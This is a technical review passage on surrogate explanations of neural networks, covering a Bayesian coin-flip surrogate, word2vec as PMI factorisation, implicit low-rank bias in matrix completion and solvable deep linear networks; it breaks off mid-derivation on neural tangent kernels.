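# Surrogate Models as Explanations of What Neural Networks Learn

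## What a surrogate explanation is and how it differs from a mechanistic one

A surrogate model is a simpler model used in place of a trained neural network to predict and explain what the network does without examining its internal parts. It may be a formula, a short decision tree, or the claim that the network behaves as if it pursued a certain objective. Engineers use surrogates for physical systems that cost too much to query directly, and cognitive scientists have built comparable models of the human mind since the 1950s, as Li, Grant and Griffiths recount in *Gaussian Process Surrogate Models for Neural Networks* (2022). A mechanistic explanation accounts for the same behaviour in terms of the network's internal parts and how they causally interact. A single network can have a good explanation of each kind, and a network that predicts coin flips is about the simplest example.

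### A network that predicts coin flips

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from arbitrary weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, takes a small step that way, and repeats this many thousands of times. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, stress that nothing in this process is hidden, since researchers can record every weight at every step. The process is still hard to understand because there are so many weights and they interact.

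Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained a network of 116,736 weights on 1.28 million sequences of coin flips. Each sequence came from a new coin whose bias was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. After each flip, the network predicted the probability that the next would be heads. Its loss was minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it had given to the side that came up, so a forecast of 0.8 for heads gives a loss of 0.32 bits if the coin lands heads and 2.32 bits if it lands tails.

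The network was a transformer, the design used in current language models. A transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers. An attention layer gives each position in the sequence a weighted average of information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward layer processes each position separately. The weights stay fixed after training, so the network can learn about a new coin only from the flips in its input. Researchers call this ability in-context learning.

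The surrogate is an ideal statistician who knows that all biases are equally likely but does not know this coin's bias. By Bayes' rule, after n flips with h heads, the statistician's probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Seven heads in ten flips give 8/12, or 0.67. Over 256 predictions, the network's total loss was 0.0002 bits lower than the statistician's, with a standard error of 0.0014 bits. For these sequences, the formula predicts the network's outputs about as well as anything could.

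The match has a mathematical reason. For any forecaster, the expected loss on coins from the training distribution splits into two terms:

expected loss = the ideal statistician's expected loss + the average divergence from the statistician's forecasts

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is never negative and is zero only when the two forecasts are identical. A network trained until it has no avoidable loss therefore makes the same forecasts as the statistician, and we can work out those forecasts before training any network.

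The endpoint changes when the coins change. Feder and Urbanke trained a second network on coins of only two kinds, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) works out the ideal forecast for the same pair of coins. The forecast depends only on s, the number of heads minus the number of tails, which gives a probability of 4^s/(1 + 4^s) that the coin is the one biased towards heads. One head moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.68. Ten heads in a row move it to just under 0.80, and it can't go above 0.80 because neither coin has a higher chance of heads. After the same ten heads, the statistician who allows for every bias would forecast 0.92. On identical sequences from the two kinds of coin, the specialised network lost 2.293 bits less than the general one, close to the difference of 2.290 bits between the two statisticians.

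None of this shows how the network computes its forecasts. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) describes one possible way. An attention layer that spreads its weight evenly over the earlier flips would produce the fraction of heads so far, and a feed-forward layer could turn that fraction into a forecast. The network must also keep track of the number of flips, because one head in one flip and ten heads in ten flips both give a fraction of 1, while the right forecasts are 0.67 and 0.92. Feder and Urbanke propose much the same roles for the two layers and label the proposal a hypothesis. "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation," they write, meaning that a network can match the statistician's scores without doing the statistician's calculation.

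Settling this question requires inspecting the network itself, as mechanistic interpretability does. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines the field as the study of a network's inner computations to translate them into algorithms that people can follow. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), researchers can either split the network into components and ask what each one does, or start from a concept the network might use and look for components that correspond to it.

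For a related inference task, *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports that, much as in the sketch, attention roughly averages two input tokens, and that a direction tracking belief appears in the network's internal state only after this step. The direction reflects which way the evidence points but not how much there is, as one might expect from an average computed without a count.

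### What a surrogate takes from the network

The coin statistician came from a derivation. Other surrogates have different origins, and a surrogate's origin affects how strongly its match with the network counts as evidence.

An as-if objective is a quantity that a network's behaviour or training outcome appears to optimise, whether or not the network represents it. Researchers derive one from the loss, the update rule and a description of the data, without using the trained network's weights or outputs. In the coin case the quantity is the training loss itself, so calling it an as-if objective adds little. The term is more informative when the derivation yields a quantity that nobody wrote down. Simon and colleagues list results of this kind for certain networks that sort inputs into classes. With a standard loss, these networks converge on the solution that leaves the widest gap between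 the classes, although the loss has no term for that gap.

A solvable simplified model takes only the training setup from the real network. The researcher keeps the data, the starting weights and the update rule, simplifies the architecture until the equations are tractable, and solves them. A much-studied example is the deep linear network, which drops every nonlinear step and leaves a chain of matrices, f(x) = W_L ⋯ W_2 W_1 x. This network can compute only what a single matrix can, but because its weights multiply one another, they still follow a curved path during training. For well-chosen data and starting weights, theorists can write that path down exactly. The solution describes the course of training, whereas an as-if objective usually describes only the end. Researchers use the real network's outputs only afterwards, to test the model.

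A researcher fits a surrogate by collecting the network's predictions on many inputs and adjusting a simpler model until it reproduces them. Páez (2024), in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, discusses rule lists and small decision trees of this kind and calls them models of models, because they represent another model, whereas a scientist's toy model represents the world. Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's on a stated set of inputs, whether or not the network is right, so a good surrogate also reproduces the network's mistakes.

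The coin formula can also be fitted, by writing it as (a + h)/(a + b + n) and choosing a and b to match the network's forecasts. This makes a and b free parameters, whose values come from the network's behaviour rather than from a derivation. The ideal statistician instead fixes a = b = 1 in advance. Good agreement is weaker evidence with fitting than without it, because the choice of a and b could have removed some of the discrepancy.

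Li and colleagues give a larger example of the same contrast. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel determines how strongly the function's values at any two inputs are correlated. Theorists can derive the kernel for certain infinitely wide networks. Li and colleagues instead estimated kernels from the predictions of finite networks, which let them study networks for which no derivation exists. The estimates captured how quickly the outputs of some deep networks vary, but the kernel they chose could not reproduce the sharp corner in the outputs of others.

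In *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience*, Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues (2020) sort models by whether they address what happens, how it happens, or why. They add that nobody can classify a model without stating its purpose. The coin formula supports this, because fitting it describes what the network does, while deriving it explains why a trained network should do that.

### Where the idea comes from

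Explaining a system by its task is older than modern neural networks. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for analysing any system that processes information, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) applies them to AI. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and the ideal solution to it. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps that approximate this solution, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. Marr illustrated the computational level with a cash register. Shoppers expect the total to be the same whatever the order of the items, and arithmetic has that property, so one can learn a good deal about the machine without opening it.

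The ideal statistician is a computational-level description, so it doesn't specify the algorithm. A network could keep a tally of heads and a tally of flips and divide at the end. Or it could store its latest forecast p instead of a tally of heads, and after each new flip x (1 for heads, 0 for tails) add (x − p)/(n + 3) to p, where n is the number of flips before the new one. The two procedures give identical forecasts on every possible sequence, so we can't distinguish them by their outputs.

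Rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson set out in 1990, turns the computational level into a method by explaining behaviour as the best response to a task and its data, given stated constraints. Researchers have to guess what task a person or animal is solving, but a neural network's training objective is written down. Ku and colleagues see this as a reason to expect the method to work well on AI. One of their examples is GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model trained mainly to predict the next piece of text. Analysis of that task suggests that such a model will do better when the right answer is a common string, even where commonness should not matter. GPT-4 correctly counted the letters in a list 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but 17% of the time when it was 29.

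The phrase "as if" comes from economics. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) argued that one can predict an expert billiard player's shots well by supposing that he plays "as if he knew the complicated mathematical formulas". Friedman did not think that players do the sums. He based his confidence on selection, since a player who could not somehow reach the same result would not be an expert. He argued likewise that firms behave as if they weighed marginal cost against marginal revenue, although they do no calculus.

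Critics have disputed this argument ever since. One, writing for Evonomics, complains that we learn nothing about billiard players from it. Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, counts the as-if formulation among the essay's ambiguous parts. It can mean that something in the player's head amounts to the calculation, or only that the calculation predicts the shots.

The selection argument is better supported for the coin network than it was for Friedman, because training selects for low loss and the equation above converts any excess loss into an exact average distance from the ideal forecasts. But that average is over coins from the training distribution, and the equation doesn't help resolve the ambiguity.

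### What fixes an explanatory task

A critic at Mises Wire puts a short question to Friedman's standard of predictive accuracy: accurate enough for what? *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper mostly about how easily interpretability methods yield false findings, has a usable answer. An explanatory task, on its account, consists of three choices:

- which questions the explanation must answer, and how much weight each one carries
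- which explanations are allowed
- how to measure the error between the explanation's answers and the network's

The best explanation is then the allowed one with the lowest average error over the questions. The paper uses "surrogate" more broadly than engineers do, to include mechanistic explanations such as a circuit (a small subnetwork responsible for a task). So the questions may be about interventions, such as what the network would output if someone set an internal value to a chosen number.

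A task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation achieves the lowest error. In the coin example, the statistician for the two-kinds world forecasts 0.5 before any flip, 0.68 after one head and 0.32 after one tail. The formula (a + h)/(a + b + n), where h is the number of heads in n flips, gives exactly the same forecasts when a = b = 8/9. If the questions stop at one flip, the two explanations have the same error, so the task is not identifiable. After ten heads in a row, however, the statistician forecasts 0.80 and the formula gives 0.92. Detecting this difference requires asking about more flips, because measuring the earlier forecasts more precisely would not reveal it.

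Whether the original surrogate, (h + 1)/(n + 2), is a good explanation of the first network also depends on the choice of questions. It is a good explanation if the questions are about forecasts on new sequences of up to 256 flips from coins like those in training. Such inputs are in distribution, meaning that they come from the same source as the training data, and on them the average divergence between the formula's forecasts and the network's is about 0.000012 bits.

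Suppose instead that we measure error by the worst forecast rather than the average, and that the inputs include 256 flips that strictly alternate between heads and tails. Random coins almost never produce such a sequence, so it is out of distribution, meaning that it differs systematically from the training data. The statistician would keep forecasting close to 0.5. The network may do the same, but the tiny average divergence is no evidence that it does.

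The formula may also fail to describe the network on longer sequences. It can forecast flip 1,000 as easily as flip 10, but the coin network uses a learned code for each input position, and training covered only 256 positions. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) measured how length affects accuracy on a different prediction task. Its transformer, trained on sequences of length 20, matched the ideal Bayesian answer almost perfectly at that length, but the error grew steadily as sequences lengthened to 30 and 50.

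The same paper also reports the effects of disabling attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer, one at a time. Disabling one particular head in the first layer did far more damage than disabling most of the others. The statistician's formula can't show which head matters, however accurate its forecasts, because it has no heads to remove.

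## Objectives derived from the training rule: word embeddings and matrix completion

Some derivations yield an as-if objective that does not appear in the loss. The best-known example concerns word2vec, a program that Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013. It learns a vector (a list of numbers, also called an embedding) for each word from a large body of text, and words with similar uses get similar vectors. Word2vec is not explicitly trained to solve analogies, but arithmetic on its vectors solves many of them. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" often gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen".

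### The table behind word2vec

Word2vec collects pairs of a word and a context word that occurs within a few positions of it. For every real pair, it makes k fake ones by keeping the word and drawing a context word at random according to its frequency. Each word has a vector w and each context word has a vector c. The model's probability that a pair is real is σ(w·c), where w·c is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the vectors to raise this probability for real pairs and lower it for fake ones.

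In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which dot products this rule favours. They gathered all the terms of the loss that involve one particular word and one particular context word. Suppose the pair occurs #(w,c) times, the two words occur #(w) and #(c) times, and there are |D| pairs in all. Random drawing then produces k·#(w)·#(c)/|D| fake copies of the pair on average. Writing x for the dot product, the pair contributes

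loss(x) = −#(w,c) · ln σ(x) − k · (#(w)·#(c)/|D|) · ln σ(−x)

The first term falls as x grows and the second rises, so there is a best value in between. At that value the derivative is zero:

#(w,c) · σ(−x) = k · (#(w)·#(c)/|D|) · σ(x)

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) equals e^x, taking logarithms gives

w·c = ln[ #(w,c)·|D| / (#(w)·#(c)) ] − ln k

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the two words. It compares how often they occur together to how often they would by chance. Computational linguists had been using it since 1990.

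If a word occurs 1,000 times among one million pairs and a context word occurs 2,000 times, chance alone would give 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 joint occurrences. If they actually occur together 20 times, the PMI is ln(20/2) = ln 10, or 2.30. With k = 5, the best dot product is ln 10 − ln 5 = 0.69. Five fakes per real pair produce about 10 fake copies of this pair against 20 real ones, so the probability that a copy is real is 20/30, or 0.67, which matches σ(0.69).

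The formula has no free parameters, because the counts come from the text and the engineer sets k. Its values, PMI − ln k, can be arranged in a table with a row for every word and a column for every context word. Word2vec never builds this table, but it behaves as if its objective were to factorise it, that is, to find vectors whose dot products reproduce the values in the cells.

The same derivation applies outside language. *InfiniteWalk* (Chanpuriya and Musco, 2020) recounts how it carries over to DeepWalk, which takes random walks through a network, such as a network of friends, and treats each walk as a sentence. The whole table has a formula in this case, so one can skip the walks and factorise the table directly. Qiu and colleagues did this and got vectors better than DeepWalk's own for classifying the members of a network.

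### Where the word2vec derivation stops

Setting the derivative to zero for one pair at a time assumes that every dot product can vary independently. That requires vectors with about as many entries as there are words. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, which makes about 36 billion dot products. Their largest vectors had 1,000 entries, which gives about 380 million adjustable numbers in all, so most dot products could not reach their optimal values.

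Pairs that never occur cause a separate problem. Their PMI is the logarithm of zero, and their loss keeps falling as x approaches minus infinity, so no finite x minimizes it.

When the vectors are too short to fit every pair exactly, reducing the error on some pairs increases it on others. The loss gives frequent pairs more weight, so word2vec performs a weighted factorisation, but the derivation doesn't identify the resulting factorisation. On 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia with k = 1, Levy and Goldberg found that the trained objective was 31.4% away from its theoretical best for vectors of 100 entries and 7.4% away for vectors of 1,000.

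Getting closer to the optimum did not reliably help, either. Levy and Goldberg also replaced the table's negative cells with zero and used its rows as word vectors. These vectors came within 0.0001% of the best possible objective value, but they scored at most 46.6% on grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", against 62.7% for word2vec. On a mixed set of analogies, they did slightly better than word2vec. The as-if objective correctly describes what the loss rewards, but it poorly predicts which vectors will be useful.

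It also does not explain why statistics about neighbouring words carry meaning. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (Allen, 2022) treats this as a separate problem and gives a probabilistic explanation of why the vectors of an analogy form an approximate parallelogram.

### Which approximation training finds, and in what order

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, dealt with short vectors by simplifying the loss first and then solving the simplified problem exactly. They made two main changes. They replaced the logarithms with the first terms of their Taylor series around zero, which makes the loss quadratic in the dot products. They also chose the weights so that every pair counts equally. (In addition, they gave each word a single vector to serve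 as both word and context.) The loss then becomes, up to constants, the total squared difference between the dot products and a new table

M = 2(r − 1)/(r + 1)

where r is the ratio of a pair's actual frequency to its chance frequency. For weak associations this is nearly the PMI: at r = 1.5, M is 0.400 and the PMI is 0.405. At r = 10 the values are 1.64 and 2.30. For a pair that never occurs, M is −2, whereas the PMI is minus infinity.

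A symmetric table like M splits into independent patterns, its eigenvectors. Each pattern assigns a score to every word and has a strength λ, its eigenvalue. With room for 200 dimensions, the best approximation keeps the 200 strongest patterns. The solution also predicts when training picks up each one. If u is the squared size of the embeddings along a pattern, then in suitable units of time

rate of change of u = u(λ − u)

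While u is tiny, it grows almost exponentially at rate λ, and it levels off at λ. It reaches λ/2 after about (1/λ)·ln(λ/u₀), where u₀ is its starting size. Training therefore adds patterns one at a time, starting with the strongest. For example, if two patterns have strengths 2 and 1 and both start at 0.0001, the stronger one reaches half its final size at time 5.0, when the weaker one has reached only 1.4% of its own. The weaker one reaches half at time 9.2.

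This solution assumes infinitesimal steps and starting weights very close to zero. For random starting weights, Karkada and colleagues dropped terms that become small and argued that these terms stay small. They expect others could turn this argument into a full proof.

They tested the prediction on two billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and vectors of 200 entries. The simplified model learned in the predicted steps, even with the noisy, finite updates of ordinary training. Word2vec followed the same overall course, but its patterns mixed slightly. When they introduced the two changes separately, the Taylor approximation hardly affected training, so the clean separation of patterns comes from weighting all pairs equally. In both models, the first three patterns corresponded to people's names, government and geography. Patterns around the eleventh still had a clear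 theme, such as military combat, but much later ones, such as the hundredth, had no obvious meaning.

The analogy scores show how much the choice of table matters:

| Vectors | Analogies solved |
|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0% |
| Simplified model, trained | 65.1% |
| Factorisation of M, with no training | 66.3% |
| Factorisation of PMI with negative cells set to zero | 50.6% |
| Factorisation of PMI | 8.4% |

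The PMI table is the exact solution when the number of dimensions is unlimited, but reducing it to 200 dimensions gives very bad vectors. A least-squares fit uses most of its capacity on pairs that rarely or never occur together, because their PMI is very negative. Karkada and colleagues add that the unlimited optimum lies in a wide, shallow basin, so gradient descent is still far from it when training stops. Approximating the loss while keeping the limit on dimensions was much more accurate than solving the loss exactly and imposing the limit afterwards.

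Most other choices of weights have no known solution, because weighted factorisation is computationally hard in general. The close match with word2vec depends partly on word2vec's recommended settings, which happen to nearly satisfy the equal-weight condition. The tests did not include other embedding methods.

### From word counts to shapes inside language models

Large language models don't train on pair counts alone, but some of what they learn may still reflect those counts. Researchers had noticed that the internal vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle and those for historical years along a rippled curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives both shapes from a regularity in text. How often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them, so April and June occur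 together about as often as September and November.

When a table has this symmetry, shifting every month by one place leaves it unchanged, and its patterns are sine and cosine waves over the year. The slowest sine and cosine complete one cycle a year and have equal strength, so plotting one against the other gives a circle. Faster waves are weaker and add ripples to the circle. In the text, association falls off roughly exponentially with the time between two dates. With a decay time of half a year and many evenly spaced dates, the twice-yearly wave would have about 52% of the amplitude of the yearly one. Historical years don't wrap around, so their curve stays open.

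The predicted curves matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues estimated the decay time from the word counts rather than fitting it to the network. For a similar map of US states, they chose the two constants by eye, but the predicted patterns were not very sensitive to them. The theory predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves correctly but usually not their absolute size, because the real table has negative eigenvalues, which the simple version of the theory rules out.

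The deviations have identifiable causes. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia discusses the wars so much that those years are not interchangeable with others. "May" sits out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma, the strongest pattern among the states separated names that are split into two tokens, such as "New York", from the rest. The researchers left that pattern out of the comparison because it reflects tokenization.

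They also tested the explanation by removing all information about how often months occur together. The circle remained in embeddings of 1,000 dimensions. They argue that associations with many other seasonal words, such as "ski" with December and "beach" with August, are enough to put the months in order. Ten strongly seasonal words restored the circle, but number words such as "one" and "seventeen" did not.

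The proofs concern word embeddings, however, so for language models this is a successful comparison and not a derivation. The theory clearly does not cover how the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer as Gemma uses a prompt that makes clear "May" is a month.

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) starts from the language model's objective, predicting the next word. To make the problem solvable, it assumes that training can place each context's vector anywhere, regardless of the architecture, and that the vectors have at least as many entries as there are words. The relevant table then records only whether a word ever follows a context, not how often. In a small artificial language of sentences like "The organism that grows roots is…", the table's strongest pattern separates plants from animals and the next separates mammals from other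 animals. The model learns stronger patterns first, as word2vec does, although this part of the derivation replaces the usual loss with a squared error. Letting context vectors go anywhere is a strong assumption, because it removes the part of a language model that computes anything from the words in the context.

### The hope for a smallest norm

Word2vec has too few dimensions to fit its table. Many modern networks, by contrast, have so many weights that countless settings fit the training data perfectly but give different outputs on new inputs. These settings all have the same training loss, yet gradient descent often ends at one that works well on new data.

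Regularisation adds a penalty to the loss to steer training towards simple solutions. *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (2026) defines implicit regularisation as the idea that an algorithm behaves as though it had such a penalty when it has none. The implied penalty is then an as-if objective.

In the simplest case, theorists know exactly which solution the training rule favors. Suppose we want two numbers with x₁ + 2x₂ = 5 and use gradient descent on the squared error, starting from (0, 0). Every step is in the direction (1, 2), so training ends at (1, 2). This is the solution with the smallest norm, or overall size, even though the loss has no term for size. Other solutions, such as (3, 1) and (5, 0), are further from zero. The result depends on the starting point, and from (2, −1) the same steps lead to (3, 1).

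Theorists hoped to extend this to neural networks by finding the right norm for each architecture. They tested the idea on matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a table from the known ones, such as predicting how customers would rate films they haven't seen. One can write the unknown matrix as a product W = W₂W₁, which is a deep linear network with two layers, and train both factors by gradient descent on the known entries.

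The main conjecture uses the singular values of a matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches space along different perpendicular directions. The number of nonzero singular values is the matrix's rank, and their sum is its nuclear norm. A low-rank matrix has a simple structure. For example, every row of a rank-1 matrix is a multiple of the same row. In 2017, Gunasekar and colleagues observed that training from small starting weights tends to give low-rank matrices, and conjectured that it finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. Arora and colleagues later conjectured that training does not minimize the same norm on every problem.

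### A two-by-two counterexample

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, answered this question with a 2 × 2 matrix whose rows are (x, 1) and (1, 0). The two 1s and the 0 are the training data, and x is missing, so any x fits. The nuclear norm is 2 when x = 0 and 10.2 when x = 10, and it grows with |x|. Every other norm also goes to infinity as |x| does. Minimising the nuclear norm would therefore give x = 0, and minimising any other norm would keep x within bounds.

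If we trained the four entries directly, x would never move, because the loss doesn't depend on it. Training the factors W₁ and W₂ instead can move x, because each weight affects several entries at once.

The proof tracks the determinant, which for a two-by-two matrix is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. Every exact solution has determinant x·0 − 1·1 = −1. Suppose training starts with a positive determinant. To become negative, the determinant would have to pass through zero, which would require a singular value to reach zero. But in a product of two or more layers, a singular value changes more slowly as it gets smaller. (The term u(λ − u) has the same effect in word2vec.) A falling singular value therefore never reaches zero, and the determinant stays positive throughout training.

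Let e be the current value of the bottom-right entry, which training pushes towards 0, and suppose for simplicity that the two off-diagonal entries have already reached 1. A positive determinant means that x·e > 1, so |x| > 1/|e|. For example, x is above 10 when e = 0.1, and above 100 when e = 0.01, where the loss is only 0.00005. Training can reduce the loss towards zero only by sending x, and with it every norm, to infinity.

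The matrix also gets closer to rank 1. With x = 100 and e = 0.01, the rows are (100, 1) and (1, 0.01). The second row is exactly one hundredth of the first, so the determinant is zero. The trained matrix's determinant stays slightly above zero. No exact solution has rank 1, but solutions with large enough x come arbitrarily close to it.

One reply in defense of norms is that the argument requires the determinant to be positive at the start, which happens only half the time under common random initialization schemes. Making the starting weights smaller doesn't change those odds, because rescaling them leaves the determinant's sign unchanged. Starting from a small multiple of the identity matrix always gives a positive determinant, and Razin and Cohen proved that for two layers the loss then goes to zero.

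Another reply is that the 2017 conjecture, read strictly, applies only when training converges to a finite matrix, which does not happen in this example. Changing the observed 0 to 0.01 removes this objection. A solution then has determinant 0.01x − 1. If the determinant starts positive, x must reach at least 100 for the loss to go to zero, whereas the nuclear norm is smallest when x is close to 0. Razin and Cohen show that, for any given norm, one can choose a replacement for the 0 that makes the trained solution's norm exceed the minimum by any desired amount.

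The proof also assumes infinitesimal steps and layers that start in balance. In experiments with ordinary gradient descent, the missing entry still grew as the loss fell, and the effect was stronger with three or more layers than with two. The runs eventually left the predicted curve, but they followed it for longer when the steps and starting weights were smaller.

The counterexample shows that no norm describes factorised matrices in general, but many narrower norm results still hold. The nuclear-norm conjecture is true in some special cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists smallest-norm results for linear models and for a model whose parameters enter as squares. It also lists results about margins (the gaps between classes), which researchers have used to explain networks trained on modular addition.

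### Low rank as the alternative

Razin and Cohen propose that training favours low rank instead. In their example, a small norm requires x to stay bounded but a low rank requires x to be enormous, and training moves towards low rank. They also experimented with factorising tensors, which are tables with more than two dimensions, and gradient descent again tended to find low-rank solutions. Factorising a tensor corresponds to training a certain kind of non-linear convolutional network.

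*Continuous Representation Methods, Theories, and Applications* (2025) describes a later extension of this theory to hierarchical tensor factorisation, which is closer to deep convolutional networks than matrix factorisation is. Training there favours a low hierarchical rank, which for the network amounts to a preference for relationships between nearby parts of the input. The same overview still gives the older explanation of matrix factorisation, a tendency towards low nuclear norm. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls the general conjecture false and lists only a "low-rank bias" in its place.

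Training is biased toward low rank, but minimizing rank is not an as-if objective in the strict sense that minimizing the norm is for linear regression. Finding the lowest-rank matrix that fits given data is computationally hard in the worst case, so we shouldn't expect gradient descent to find it every time. Razin and Cohen describe training as a local search for low rank. For most networks, there is also no settled definition of the rank of an input-output function.

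*Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization* (2025) attributes the low rank to how training grows the matrix, amplifying some directions and suppressing others. Karkada, Simon and colleagues found the same kind of growth in their simplified word2vec, where stopping early limits the rank of the embeddings but not their norm. Such an explanation describes the path of training, so it still applies to the two-by-two matrix, where training never reaches a solution that an objective could single out.

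## Solvable simplified models compared with trained networks

To get equations they can solve, theorists have removed a network's non-linear steps, made its layers infinitely wide, or limited how much of an image it can use at once. Nobody uses these simplified networks in practice, so their value as surrogates depends on how well their solutions describe the networks people do use.

### Learning one distinction at a time

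*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) studies a deep linear network that learns facts such as "a canary can fly". The input x identifies an item, and the output W₂W₁x is a list of its predicted properties. Gradient descent on the squared error adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂.

The solution starts from the table of correlations between items and properties. A singular value decomposition splits this table into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern over the items with a pattern over the properties and has a strength s. Suppose the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The strongest mode covers what all four share, and the next separates animals from plants. Two weaker modes separate the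 canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. The strengths of the four modes are in the ratio √7 : √3 : 1 : 1, or about 2.6 : 1.7 : 1 : 1.

If the starting weights are small, the steps are small and the inputs are uncorrelated, each mode grows independently of the others. Let a be the strength that a mode has reached in the network so far. Then

τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the unit of time. Apart from constants, this is the growth law that Karkada, Simon and colleagues found for their simplified word2vec. The factor (s − a) is the remaining error. The factor a appears because the update to each matrix is proportional to the other matrix, so learning is slow while both are small. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

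a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

A mode reaches half its final strength s at t = (τ/2s)·ln(s/a₀ − 1), where a₀ is its initial strength and τ is the time constant of learning. With a₀ = 0.01, a mode of strength 4 is half learned after ln(399)/8 = 0.75 units of τ, and a mode of strength 1 after ln(99)/2 = 2.30. In a network with a single matrix, every mode approaches its target exponentially at the same rate, so both would be half learned at about 0.69. Depth therefore causes both the sudden transitions and the learning of stronger modes first.

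Psychologists have observed similar patterns in children, who usually learn broad categories before narrow ones, go through long plateaus followed by abrupt reorganisation, and firmly hold some false beliefs in between. The four items show how a false belief can arise. Once the network has fully learned the two strongest modes, its prediction for "can fly" is 0.5 for both the canary and the salmon. The salmon's value has risen from zero, and it returns to zero only when the network learns the mode that separates the two animals. Saxe and colleagues also show mathematically why some items are more typical of their category than others and why coherent categories are easier to learn.

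As evidence that their solution applies to non-linear networks, Saxe and colleagues compare the map of internal representations they derived with one from an earlier simulation. In that simulation, a non-linear network learning about living things first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. The two maps look much the same, but Saxe and colleagues describe the match as qualitative and do not measure fidelity.

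The solution determines the first matrix only up to a rotation, so it predicts how similar the internal representations of any two items will be, but not what any single neuron does. If two networks start from different random weights, these similarities should match, while individual neurons should behave differently.

Linear networks cannot learn many tasks. Suppose the input has one number for colour and another for shape, each either +1 or −1, and a property belongs only to red squares and blue circles. The best linear prediction is then the same for all four kinds of object. The canary example avoids this problem because each item has a separate input, so a single matrix can store any table of properties.

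### When a concept has a single direction

Interpretability researchers often look for directions in a network's internal space that represent concepts. A direction from "circle" to "square" is most useful if it is the same for red and blue objects, because a detector trained on red objects will then also work on blue ones. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) measure this by the cosine of the angle between the red and blue directions, which is 1 when they are parallel. Earlier theories predicted a cosine of 1 at the end of training. But when Yang and colleagues trained a deep convolutional network on pictures of coloured shapes, the cosine did not rise steadily, and it levelled off well below 1.

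For a two-layer linear network, they solved the whole path exactly. The cosine ends at

α = (1 − √(ν_x·ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x·ν_y))

Here ν_x is the strength, in the inputs, of the pattern that sets red squares and blue circles apart from the other objects, divided by the strength of the pattern for shape. ν_y is the same ratio for the target outputs. If both are 0.25, the cosine ends at 0.6. If the targets are separate labels for colour and shape, ν_y is zero and the cosine ends at 1, so the earlier result is a special case.

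The solution assumes that the output layer is always at its best setting for the current features, as if it learned much faster than the layer below, and that the data have a certain symmetry. Yang and colleagues then extended the theory to infinitely wide non-linear networks. They proved for two common non-linear functions that the directions are less parallel after the non-linear step than just before it. They found evidence of this in DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, and in the language model Gemma 4. Removing non-linear steps in these models made the directions more parallel and helped detectors carry over to new contexts. This is better evidence than a resemblance between two maps, because the theory predicted something about large networks that researchers could then check. However, the theory predicts only the direction of the effect, not its size.

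### Infinitely wide networks and frozen features

Theorists can also make the equations solvable by keeping the non-linear steps and letting the number of neurons in each layer go to infinity. In 2018, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed that under a common scaling of the weights, a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel then governs training. For any two inputs, the kernel measures how much a training step on one changes the output for the other. Because the kernel stays constant, the equations are linear, and theorists can calculate the network's output for any input at any point in training.

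The kernel stays constant because the features stop changing. A network with only two weights and output w₁w₂ shows why. We can think of w₁ as computing a feature and w₂ as reading it out. If the target is 1 and a = w₁w₂, gradient descent gives

da/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(1 − a)

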